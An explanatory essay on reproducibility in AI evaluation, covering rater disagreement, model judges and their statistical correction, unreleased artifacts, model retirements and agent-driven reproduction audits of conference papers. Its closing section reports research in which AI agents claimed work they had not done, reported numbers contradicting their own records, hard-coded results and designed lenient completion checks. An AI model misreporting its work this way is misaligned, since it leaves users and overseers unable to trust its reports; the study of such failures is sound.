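| Factual errors in definitions | 2, 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats put the systems in the original order. A ranking can hold even when the scores change. The new raters of the children's questions were stricter throughout, but they agreed with the original raters about which system was best. The results for the definitions were reproduced much less closely. Both original raters had found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions, while both new raters found one in 57%, 51% and 54%. When the new lab counted every definition in which at least one rater saw an error, all three systems scored 78%.

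The evaluation of overall summary quality most resembles the insurance team's, with two systems, four raters and a few dozen items. One lab that repeated it found the same winner as the original study, and the other lab found the opposite result.

From 2023 to 2025, the variation was below 10 in eight of 26 experiments, between 10 and 30 in 13, and above 30 in five. Results tended to be steadier in experiments with more raters or only a few possible answers. But the variation was 2.8 in one experiment with only three raters, and 84.8 in another where more than 130 raters per study counted contradicted facts. Part of the 84.8 may come from the measure itself, since dividing by a small average count makes a small difference look large. Belz and colleagues called the 2025 round "likely the last edition" of the series.

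For the three experiments with conflicting results, the organisers also had language models do the rating. The models ranked the systems in the original order for the definitions and the overall quality of summaries, but their results for the restyled sentences were mixed. Belz and colleagues take strong agreement among the models and one set of raters as a sign that those raters are closer to the truth. That is reasonable only if the models don't all make the same mistakes. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), three models and two clinical experts rated 330 invented cases. The models agreed almost perfectly with one another under every condition. But on one item, for cases written from the plainest prompt, agreement among all five raters fell to 0.10, mainly because the models and the experts disagreed.

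### Why authors use model judges

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of people. Its main attraction is that it saves experts time. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* estimates that four models answering 40 clinical cases would produce 1,600 to 2,000 pages, and a reader would need expertise in three specialties to assess them.

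At one major conference, the share of papers on generating longer texts that included a human evaluation fell from 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, although the number that did rose from 192 to 351. These figures come from Mei and colleagues, who used language models to sort the papers.

Model judges tend to favor longer and more confident answers, answers in a particular position, and text they generated themselves. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for position but not for length. Their agreement with experts also varies by field. *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites one study in which experts agreed with a model on the correctness of clinical answers 75% of the time, and another in which agreement was much lower in dietetics and mental health.

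Authors usually check the judge against people on a small sample, report the agreement, and then use the judge to score everything else. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports on rare diseases, compares its judge with clinicians on 30 assessments. The two agreed on factuality in 23 (77%, with an interval of about 59% to 88%). They agreed on hallucination (invented content) in all 30 because both passed every report. A judge that always answered "pass" would have agreed just as often, so the perfect score is no evidence that the judge can detect a hallucination.

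A larger check can also have flaws. In *ReproRepo* (2026), a model judge decided whether problems that an AI agent had found in published code matched those that users had reported. One person reviewed 150 of its decisions and agreed with 85%. The reviewer couldn't see the judge's labels but could read its reasons, which may well have revealed the labels. The sample also contained 100 pairs that the judge had labelled as matches and only 50 that it had labelled as non-matches. The judge found 93% of the true matches in this sample, but it would have found only 58% if the sample had contained 500 pairs labelled as non-matches and the error rates had stayed the same.

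### Correcting a judge with human labels

Even a judge that agrees with people on most items can bias a comparison if its errors favor one system. Suppose the insurance team has a model judge compare the two pipelines' answers to all 400 questions, and the judge picks the new pipeline in 260 pairs (65%). With a margin of error of ±4.7 points, the result looks decisive. On the 50 pairs that people also rated, the judge agreed with the raters on 40 (80%), but it picked the new pipeline 33 times and the raters picked it 29 times.

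Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends correcting such scores with prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. In its simplest form,

corrected share = judge's share on all items + average of (human − judge) on the labelled items

The judge favored the new pipeline by 8 points more than the raters did, so the corrected share is 65 − 8 = 57%. The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 50 pairs. If n is the number of human labels, N the number of items and ρ² the squared correlation between judge and human scores, the labels are worth

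effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here ρ² is about 0.34, so 50 labels combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 72 labels alone. With the best weighting of those scores, the estimate is still about 57%, with a margin of roughly ±11 points. The judge makes the human evaluation somewhat more precise, but the result no longer looks decisive.

The correction works only if the team chose the 50 pairs at random from the 400 and didn't use them to adjust the judge's prompt. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each system and a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the labels as informative as roughly one and a half times as many without the judge. A judge with a ρ² below 0.2 isn't worth using.

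Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, applies this correction to nine common statistical tests. In simulations in which the systems were equally good and the judge was biased, the corrected tests reported a false difference about 5% of the time, as they should. Uncorrected tests did so far more often. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false difference was greatest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers commonly call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no ratings, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

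The likely reason that better agreement leads to more false positives with biased judges is that a noisy judge's random errors obscure its bias, whereas with a precise judge even a small, consistent bias becomes statistically significant. Judges without bias produced the normal 5% of false positives at every level of agreement. The practical danger depends on how closely real judges' biases resemble the ones Arawjo simulated.

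Arawjo demonstrated the danger on real data, using 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had given the topics nearly equal average scores. Arawjo averaged the ratings of six model judges, and on 30 essays per topic their agreement with people was 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial. A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo then repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of labelled essays. The corrected analysis would have led to a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as the human ratings alone. Adding the judges' scores to 30 human labels per topic gave about the same precision as 47 human labels per topic.

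Arawjo picked this dataset because the topics' true averages were so close, which means it can't show how often published findings are wrong. The software also treats the judge as perfect when the judge and the raters agree on every labelled item, a gap that matters for cases like the hallucination check in *MedCaseAgent*. Arawjo suggests adding a few artificial disagreements, and disclosing them, until the software has a safeguard. No correction can make up for poor human labels, because it adjusts the judge towards the raters' decisions.

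### Using scarce experts well

At ten minutes a pair, one insurance specialist would need 50 hours to judge 300 pairs, and a panel of three would need 150 hours in total. Few teams can get that much expert time. Replacing the specialists with a crowd of cheaper raters could make the result more precise but less relevant, because a lay reader may not notice that an answer overlooks an exclusion clause.

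A small panel can be enough when the criterion is clear. In the study of the oral cancer guideline, raters could check answers against a published text, and the reliability of the three-rater average was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity. The accuracy figure implies a reliability of about 0.89 for a single rater, so the second and third raters added little. For the clinicians who rated diabetes advice, reliability for clinical accuracy was 0.087, so that study needed either more raters or a clearer definition of clinical accuracy.

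Teams can also use the same hours better. If the three insurance raters had judged mostly different pairs, with a few in common to measure agreement, their 150 votes would have covered nearly 150 pairs instead of 50. However, single votes are noisier than majorities and may pull the result towards 50%. Teams can also use a random sample of expert labels to correct a model judge, provided the judge tracks the experts well enough.

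Experts are also useful for finding serious errors, which matter even in a small sample. One confirmed answer that promises insurance cover that the policy excludes proves that the pipeline can make that mistake. If a specialist finds no such answer among 50 chosen at random, that is less informative, because the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

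## Data, models and code that others cannot get

A rival insurer that doubted the 78% result would need the team's data and code to repeat the test on the same questions, but the team released neither.

### What a second team needs

A pipeline has more parts than a single model, so there is more to pass on. Each missing part causes a different problem.

| Missing item | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
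| Data and splits | New questions may be easier or harder, and nobody can look for overlap between training and test data |
| Prompts | The second team has to write its own, which can change the score by several points |
| Exact model version | The same name may now lead to a different model |
| Decoding settings, such as temperature and length limit | Answers may vary more, or stop before they reach a conclusion |
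| Retrieval snapshot (the searchable documents as they stood on the day) | The search step finds different passages |
| Tool definitions | An agent can't take the same actions |
| Judge settings | The same answers get different marks |
| Logs | Nobody can re-mark the original answers or see where two runs diverged |

Logs are the most useful item when nothing else is available. Given the 800 saved answers from the two insurance pipelines, the rival could re-mark them and recalculate the error bars without running either pipeline. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested fifteen hosted models between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and by 17 August the provider had withdrawn ten of them. The raw outputs survive, so others can still check the analysis, though they can't put new questions to those ten models through that provider.

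### Re-running software engineering studies

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published work, starting with 85 studies. Of these, 78 came from the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). They chose the other seven from that year's Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE) because these papers had an artifact badge, which organisers award to papers that share their materials.

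Of the 85 studies, 69 used OpenAI models, and the researchers kept only those so that they could use one set-up for all of them. Eighteen of the 69 seemed at first to come with complete, working artifacts, but the researchers could run only five. They chose not to contact the original authors, who might have been able to get some of the others working.

Among the 18 studies, six had missing files, six had problems with software library versions, and five had faults in the code. Five depended on models that OpenAI had retired, which was the only obstacle specific to commercial language models.

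The researchers ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500. They counted an original value as reproducible if it fell within a range that should cover about 95% of runs. To estimate that range, they used the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observed scores random weights, repeats this 10,000 times and averages the resulting percentiles.

| Task | Original values inside the range | One example (original, then range) |
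|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0 of 2 | 79.9% correct; 45.6–55.3% |
| Summarising code | none | score of 16.4 for Python; 14.5–15.5 |
| Writing text-search patterns | 5 of 26 | 11.8% right first time; 7.5–9.2% |
| Finding security flaws | about two-thirds | 75.2% precision; 53.1–81.5% |
| Parsing logs | 25 of 32 | 0.881 on one dataset; 0.896–0.902 |

Angermeir and colleagues concluded that the last two studies were partly reproducible and the first three were not. None of the five was fully reproducible, but nobody ran the other 80, so this result does not cover all 85.

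Their criterion is easier to meet when results are noisy. The security study's precision passed because it varied between 50% and 82% from run to run, while the log parser failed on one dataset by 0.015. The code-translation study missed by about 30 points, far too much to be run-to-run noise. But the paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so the second team may have tested a different model.

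The summarising study may be the most worrying for anyone choosing a method, because the ranking of the methods changed in the repeat as well as their scores. In the original tests, the study's proposed way of adding information to the prompt beat a simpler prompt. In the repeat, possibly on a newer version of GPT-3.5, the proposed method kept a slight lead for Java but fell behind for Python and PHP.

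The badges were little help in predicting any of this. A "reusable" badge is supposed to mean that an artifact is complete, documented and working. A year after the conferences, eight of the artifacts with that badge didn't meet those requirements; the paper gives the total with the badge as 16 in one place and 15 in another. Four were incomplete, three didn't work and one lacked adequate instructions. A preliminary check found that most artifacts had not changed since 2024, so either the software around them had changed or the original reviewers had been lenient. Of the five studies that ran, three had passed an artifact evaluation and two had not. One study in each group was partly reproducible. Five studies are too few to show that badges are useless, but they give no evidence that a badge makes a published result more likely to be reproduced.

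### Inspecting papers on a larger scale

Re-running studies is slow, so other researchers have inspected many more papers without running the code. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and the repositories they linked to. Only 13.3% had none of the problems the researchers looked for.

| Problem | Share of papers |
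|---|---|
| Restricted access or unclear licence | 35.9% |
| Missing, incomplete or unrunnable code | 35.5% |
| No exact versions of data, models or software | 32.2% |
| Incomplete description of the computing set-up | 21.1% |
| Missing model details, such as prompts or settings | 9.2% |
| Missing or poorly described data | 8.0% |
| Poor instructions | 3.6% |

Some of these figures must be too low. Siddiq and colleagues also report that 199 papers did not give their exact prompts and 88 did not document settings such as temperature. Both omissions should count as missing model details, yet only 59 papers have that label.

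Inspecting artifacts without running them can also overstate how many are usable. Siddiq and colleagues checked 477 links to code and found that 19 were broken or private and 64 led to incomplete or unrunnable material, so more than four in five looked usable. In the smaller study, 18 artifacts looked usable but only five ran.

Among the 2025 papers in the set of 640, 7 of 34 with a badge had code problems (21%), compared with 46 of 135 without one (34%), by the paper's counts. Missing version numbers were more common in papers with a badge, at 17 of 34 (50%) compared with 52 of 135 (39%). The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that badge reviewers check whether code runs at the time of review and pay less attention to whether it will keep running.

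The share of papers with code problems fell from 44% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while the share with missing versions rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. Nearly all the recent papers come from three leading conferences, and the older ones come from a wider mix of venues. This difference could explain the improvement in code, but it is less likely to explain the increase in missing versions, because leading conferences should be stricter.

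Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, looked at 55 papers on systems with several steps, such as searching documents, calling tools and judging the output. Even counting linked repositories, 75% of the papers lacked randomness controls (a seed, a number of runs or a sampling method), 61% lacked records of intermediate steps, and 37% lacked the prompts or criteria for judging answers. The paper proposes a reporting card to fill such gaps.

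Pattnayak and Bhatia then took 20 of the papers and tried to reconstruct each evaluation on paper, succeeding with two. They used only the article and its appendix and ignored code repositories, where authors often put their prompts and settings. A real second team would open the repository, so the result overstates how hard these evaluations are to reconstruct. The two successes are also puzzling, because a success required a fully specified model, prompt and decoding settings, but in the paper's breakdown, none of the 20 fully specifies any of these.

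Missing randomness controls are the most common obstacle but also one of the easier ones to work around, because a second team can run the system ten times without the original seed and compare averages. A missing prompt is a bigger problem because the team has to write its own, which means it is testing a different system.

### Commercial models that change

The name of a commercial model may not identify the version a paper used. Providers often offer both an alias, such as gpt-4o, which can move to a newer version, and dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which are meant to stay fixed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the alias deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while DeepSeek changed the model behind it across ten documented releases, so a paper that gives only the alias could refer to any of them.

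A model snapshot doesn't fix everything that affects the answers a user gets. The provider may add a hidden system prompt (standing instructions), a safety filter and a router that decides which model handles a request. A host can also quantize the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory, and this can change its answers. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Users can't see most of these settings, so they can't report them.

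Abraham and Bucknall examined public documents and interfaces from nine providers and found no way for an outsider to verify that the model now answering requests is the one in the published evaluation. They also judged that the terms of service at six of the nine could restrict independent benchmarking. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence. The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often providers secretly change models. Verification is technically possible, though. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, and users can still call old versions by that code.

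Direct evidence of changes is less complete. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting the band gaps of materials. In November 2024, a change to OpenAI's service substantially changed the size of the errors within a day.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated GPT-4o snapshot to evaluate other agents. In May 2026 the researchers measured a strong effect in eight runs. In June they repeated the protocol and got exactly zero in all eight. They consider a silent update to the model the only plausible explanation. If they are right, researchers can't rely on even a dated snapshot to stay the same. But eight exact zeros could equally come from a fault in the test program, such as a failure to read the model's replies.

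### Commercial models that disappear

Model retirements are much easier to document because providers publish the dates. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice on its *Model deprecations* page, and peer review can easily take longer than that.

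Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured the effect on 74,029 papers about language processing. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model (one whose weights are not public) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, providers had marked for retirement or withdrawn at least one version used in 71.6% of those papers, and had already shut down at least one used in 34.3%. A paper counts towards these figures even if its only outdated model was a baseline. In 1,348 papers, about 7%, all the closed models used from these providers had been shut down, so nobody can re-run that part of the work through an official service. Only 14% of model mentions gave an exact snapshot, so for many of the others Dong and colleagues had to use the retirement date of the whole model family.

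Biomedical papers also rely on models that providers retire. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of models from the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after its retirement. The 42% figure is already out of date because the study treated GPT-4o, the second most common model, as having no retirement date.

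Fine-tuned models are retired too. If the insurance team had fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI, its model would stop working on the same day as the original. The rival insurer couldn't train a replacement because OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will end it for existing customers in January 2027.

Model settings can also become unavailable. Anthropic's interface version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Earlier versions still accept the setting for older models, which Anthropic is gradually retiring. Researchers trying to replicate a paper that reports "temperature 0.2" may soon be unable to use that setting.

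Other hosts may keep a model available after its developer retires it. Amazon, for example, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic's own service dropped it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make old models available again but has set no date, and outsiders can't use the preserved weights in the meantime.

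Authors can also run their test on an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can download and keep. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a downloaded version stays fixed. If the insurance team added one to its table, the rival could rerun that model years later and check whether the data, code and marking produced the printed score. This would not confirm the commercial model's 78%, but it would rule out many possible mistakes.

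### When the data has to stay private

The insurance team may have good reasons to withhold its questions. Customers mention illnesses, addresses and family disputes, and removing their names doesn't always hide who they are. The policies may belong to another company whose licence lets the team use them but not publish them. Keeping the questions secret can also improve the test, because a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The team's employer may also have a legitimate interest in keeping its prompts from competitors, but readers then have to take the company's word for the result.

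Counts of unavailable material don't always separate restricted access from carelessness. Siddiq and colleagues include data that requires approval in their 35.9%, so a paper using data from a hospital that vets applicants is counted the same way as one with a licence file left out by mistake. Angermeir and colleagues call for conferences to make sharing mandatory, with an allowance for sensitive data.

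Privacy rarely requires withholding everything, however. The team could still publish the model version, the settings, the marking rules and a table with one row per question, listing a code number for the policy and which pipelines answered correctly. From those 400 rows, readers could calculate the paired standard error and see whether the mistakes cluster on a few policies, though they couldn't check whether the answers were marked correctly.

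The team could release a synthetic sample with the code, perhaps 50 invented questions and a few invented policies in the same format as the real ones. Outsiders could then run the pipeline, look for bugs, and see how the marking program scores a half-right answer. Their score would be weak evidence about the 78%, since invented questions tend to be tidier than the ones customers write. The team would also need to check the sample for real details, especially if they made it by having a language model rewrite genuine records.

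With controlled access, an approved researcher signs an agreement and works with the real data, often on the data owner's computer. The researcher can repeat the whole test, search for duplicates between training and test questions, and read the pipelines' wrong answers. Everyone else has to trust the researcher's account, and the owner can turn down applicants it expects to be critical. The agreement may also forbid sending records to an outside company, in which case the researcher can re-run a pipeline that works locally but not one built on a commercial model.

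An independent body can also hold the test questions, run each team's system and publish the score. Readers then know that the team didn't mark its own work. If the body also limits attempts and publishes the results of all of them, readers know that the team didn't report only its best one. They still can't judge whether the questions are sensible or the reference answers correct, so they have to rely on the body's competence. If the system calls a commercial model, the secret questions also reach that model's provider.

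The rival insurer could also help without seeing the team's data. If the team lent it both finished pipelines, the insurer could run them on its own customers' questions and publish only the scores. This wouldn't confirm the original 78%, but it would show whether the new pipeline is still ahead at a different company, which nobody could learn from the original 400 questions.

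## What happens when others re-run published results

Angermeir and colleagues needed five researchers and purpose-built software to try to reproduce 18 studies. In 2026, other groups gave this kind of work to coding agents, which can read a code repository, write and run programs, and try again when something breaks. One of these efforts covered more than 2,000 papers.

Agents had been much worse at this shortly before. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent earned 21% of the available marks. Human experts who tried some of the same papers earned 41%, so a failed attempt was weak evidence that a paper was wrong. Grading a single attempt could take an expert tens of hours, so the team built a model judge to do it. Mass reproduction became affordable once agents could do most of the running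 and models most of the marking, though computing time is still expensive.

### From a paper to a set of verdicts

The first step in re-running a paper is to split it into claims specific enough to test, because "our method works" is too vague. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) gives as examples an error below 5% and a 95% interval that covers the test data. The insurance paper would yield about three claims: the new pipeline scores 78%, it beats the old one by four points, and raters prefer its answers.

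Whether a re-run confirms a result depends partly on how the claim is worded. Suppose an agent could retrain both insurance pipelines with new seeds and test them on the same 400 questions. If each pipeline's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as assumed earlier, the published lead and the re-run lead will typically differ by about √(4 × 1.5²) = 3 points, because each lead contains noise from two pipelines. The new pipeline would win again about nine times in ten, but its lead would be within one point of the published four points only about one time in four. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same re-run if one checks whether the new pipeline is better and the other checks whether it is four points better.

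*Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide that the model-hosting company Hugging Face wrote for agents in a public challenge, describes how to re-run a paper's experiments. The agent reads the paper and any released code, tries the code on a small scale, and then runs at least one larger experiment on rented hardware where feasible. It records each command and its output in a public logbook with one page per claim, and states how the scale and cost compare with a full replication. If the authors released no code, the agent has to write its own, which makes the attempt a replication. A replication can fail simply because the paper left out a detail.

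A language model called the Logbook Judge then gives a verdict on each claim. Under Hugging Face's (2026) rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earns two points. A reproduction at "toy" scale, for example on a fraction of the data, earns one point, and an inconclusive test earns none. Giving reproduction and falsification equal points is sensible because it gives participants no reason to prefer either result. But the scoring also rewards covering as many papers as possible, and the verdicts are based on the evidence that participants chose to collect.

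### The ICML 2026 challenge

Hugging Face ran the challenge with alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Anyone could pick a paper accepted by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and have an agent test its claims. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the organisers' account, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The outcomes overlap because a paper can have both verified and falsified claims.

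| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| All claims reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 (11%) |

Many other claims stayed inconclusive because artifacts were missing or the agent had run only a small test.

Having one verified claim is a low bar. If a paper has five claims and each has an independent 13% chance of passing, there is an even chance that at least one passes. A typical paper also had about fifteen chances to have a claim falsified, since Abid's total of 35,908 claims comes to about five per logbook and there were about three logbooks per paper. If agents wrongly falsified just 1.7% of sound claims, independently of one another, 23% of papers would have a falsified claim even if every paper were correct. This calculation shows that a small error rate could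 be enough to produce the 23%, but not that the 23% is all error, because real mistakes cluster and some papers attracted far more attempts than others.

A forum reply to ProCreations, the participant who came second, gives some information on the actual error. The person who wrote it rebuilt the leaderboard from its public data and found that 405 claims, from 240 papers, had received both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. For 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified, another participant's logbook had led to a "verified" verdict on identical wording.

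One of these disagreements concerned a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 itself in 60 configurations and found that the result failed there. Another participant tested four values further inside the range and one near the edge, and attributed the mismatch near the edge to slow convergence. The same model, GLM-5.2, judged both logbooks, and each verdict fitted the evidence in its logbook. ProCreations had run the better test, so a falsification can be right even when someone else contradicts it, but a reader can't tell whether it is from the verdict alone.

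The results also depend heavily on the participant. In the leader's 363 logbooks, 1,770 of 1,941 claims (91%) counted as verified, while across the whole challenge about half the papers had no verified claims. The leader may have been better at running agents, or may have picked easier papers, since participants chose their own. Either way, the overall rates depend on a good deal besides the papers. The leader worked through about 19 papers a day, which leaves little time to read each paper or the agent's work.

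According to Abid, the problems that people confirmed include a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. In another case, short experiments had missed counterexamples that appeared only late in a run. Some authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. Reviewers also found that some of the reported falsifications were wrong.

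### The SAI audit

In July 2026, SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an audit of all 168 papers that ICML had selected for oral presentation, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. Because the audit covered every oral paper, it avoids the problem of participants choosing which papers to re-run. SAI's system downloads the code, models and data, sets up the software, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper.

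The fullest account is *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: we no longer read papers"), a 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. It reports that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The system reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

Press reports give different totals for the papers behind those two counts. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article for the outlet QbitAI, gives 92 papers instead of 105, counting only those with at least five checkable claims. The stated condition makes 92 the safer denominator, but the choice hardly changes the shares, which are 37% and 9% of 92 papers, or 32% and 8% of 105. A more serious problem is that 程 describes the remaining 58 papers as impossible to reproduce. SAI reproduced 40% or fewer of the claims in each of these papers, so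 some of their results did come out as published.

SAI's median score was 28–30%, whether it counted papers with at least one, three or five checkable claims. This score counts experiments that never ran as failures. When SAI left out experiments that its system had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on the hardware, the median rose to 42–50%, with 42% among papers with at least three checkable claims. For example, if three of a paper's ten claims reproduce, four fail and three are never tested, the paper scores 30% by the basic count and 43% with the untested claims excluded. The 13-point difference comes from the auditor's budget and hardware.

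Even the higher figure mixes several kinds of failure. 机器之心 lists missing files, incomplete instructions, broken software libraries, code that wouldn't run, and output that differed from the paper's. Only differing output is evidence against a published number. Four papers relied on models that providers had since withdrawn, so nobody could repeat those results.

A few findings are much more specific. One paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. Another paper reported a table of scores from a model judge, but its code included neither the judge nor a script to produce the table. A reader can check either point in minutes without trusting SAI's agents. This matters because SAI's success rates are self-reported, like the results it audits, and SAI has some commercial interest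 in showing that papers need more review.

SAI's cost estimates explain why so many experiments were not run. At Google Cloud's list prices, a full re-run of an oral paper would cost a median of about $8,900. For 17 of the 105 papers it would cost more than $100,000, and for the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. The first 750 participants in the ICML challenge received $20 of computing credit each, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). That is $15,000 altogether, less than the price of two median re-runs, although participants could also spend their own money. Agents have greatly reduced the labour cost of reproduction, but experiments that took a month on a large cluster still take about that long to repeat in full.

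Audits can do better when they involve the authors. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes agents that checked 74 figures and 59 tables for a conference. Authors could then clarify or correct what the agents had flagged. People compared every regenerated plot with the published one by eye, and all the plots from runs that finished within budget were good matches. This result excludes runs that failed or hit the budget limit, and matching by eye is less strict than matching numbers. The agents ran commands for only 6.34 hours.

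### Comparing papers with their code

Checking whether a paper's code could have produced its results takes fewer resources than repeating the experiments. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, built AuditOwl to do this and tried it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. An agent looks for the code behind each result and lists where the paper and code disagree. In a further pass, the system tries to refute each finding. Those that remain cite the exact places in the paper and the code, and for about half of them the agent also wrote a small program to test the finding.

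AuditOwl found code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. It could find the code behind every result it traced in only 8% of the papers. Most discrepancies were missing code or differences between the described and implemented methods, but it also found ordinary bugs and serious methodological problems.

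SAI's sample of ICML oral papers had a lower rate of public code, 104 of 168 (62%), than the sample used by Iversen and colleagues. SAI's sample includes theoretical work, which may have no experiments to release, while Iversen and colleagues sampled only empirical papers, so the lower rate doesn't show that ICML's best authors are less willing to share code.

AuditOwl also has the most useful human check of any of these audits. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of its findings, from 30 papers, and judged two (1.7%) incorrect and another ten trivial. With a sample this small, the true share of incorrect findings could plausibly be as high as 6%, which would still be good. However, the researchers only checked problems AuditOwl had reported, so their review doesn't measure how many it missed. A real discrepancy also doesn't make a result false, since a table may be correct even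 if its authors forgot to upload the script for it.

*ReproRepo* gives a rough idea of how much an agent misses when it can read a paper and its code but not run anything. It collects 7,553 complaints that people had posted on GitHub, where most researchers share code, after trying to use the software from 1,149 NeurIPS and ICLR papers. Without seeing the complaints, agents listed the problems they expected each paper's users to have.

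The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one related problem in its top ten findings for about 90% of the ICLR 2026 papers. This headline result has the same weakness as counting papers with one verified claim. The agent found a related problem for 58% of the individual complaints and the exact problem for only 25%. It did best on missing files and mismatched settings, which leave traces in the code. It did worse on late crashes and on programs that run normally but print the wrong number, which is usually the error readers of an applied paper most want to catch.

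Some of the agent's other findings may have been right, since users often report only the first problem they meet. The researchers checked 89 papers with a single complaint where the agent's top finding was something else, and found concrete evidence in the code for the agent's finding in all 89. They also report a false-positive rate of at most 3.5%, but this measures only whether an agent still reported a problem after the authors had fixed it, so an agent that invented a new problem would not raise the rate. All the papers in the collection had at least one complaint, so the study can't show how agents behave on code without faults. An audit with the best agent cost $1.26 on average, so an author could easily afford one before submitting a paper.

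程 describes an earlier system, based on GPT-5, that read published AI papers and flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of them. It flagged 4.7 errors per paper on average, and about 83% of its flags were right. With that many flags, nearly every paper will have at least one, and the 99.2% figure doesn't separate minor errors, such as a mistyped equation, from errors that invalidate a result. The system also missed about four in ten of the real errors.

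### When the agent is at fault

An agent that re-runs a paper also reports what it did, and the report may be wrong. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine agents on original research. Scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Each agent wrote a paper for every follow-up, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check.

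The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the agent's own records (85), and claims to have finished work that the agent had not done (68). Only two papers had hard-coded results, where a program prints a number it never calculated. A paper failed if it broke even one integrity condition. Under a looser rule that required meeting only 90% of the conditions, 104 papers would still have failed.

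The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. It had the best record, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, four for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for the other six agents. Model judges tend to favour their own text, so GPT-6 Astra's lead is less certain than the overall failure rate. There was no comparison group of human scientists, some of whose papers would surely fail a check this strict too.

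The agents failed for reasons that could also affect reproductions. Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments, left four out of the schedule by mistake, and then based its completion check on that schedule, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete. An agent that checks its work this way could easily report that it had tested all of a paper's claims when it had skipped one. In 21 attempts, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier, which in a reproduction would mean testing a weaker claim than the published one.

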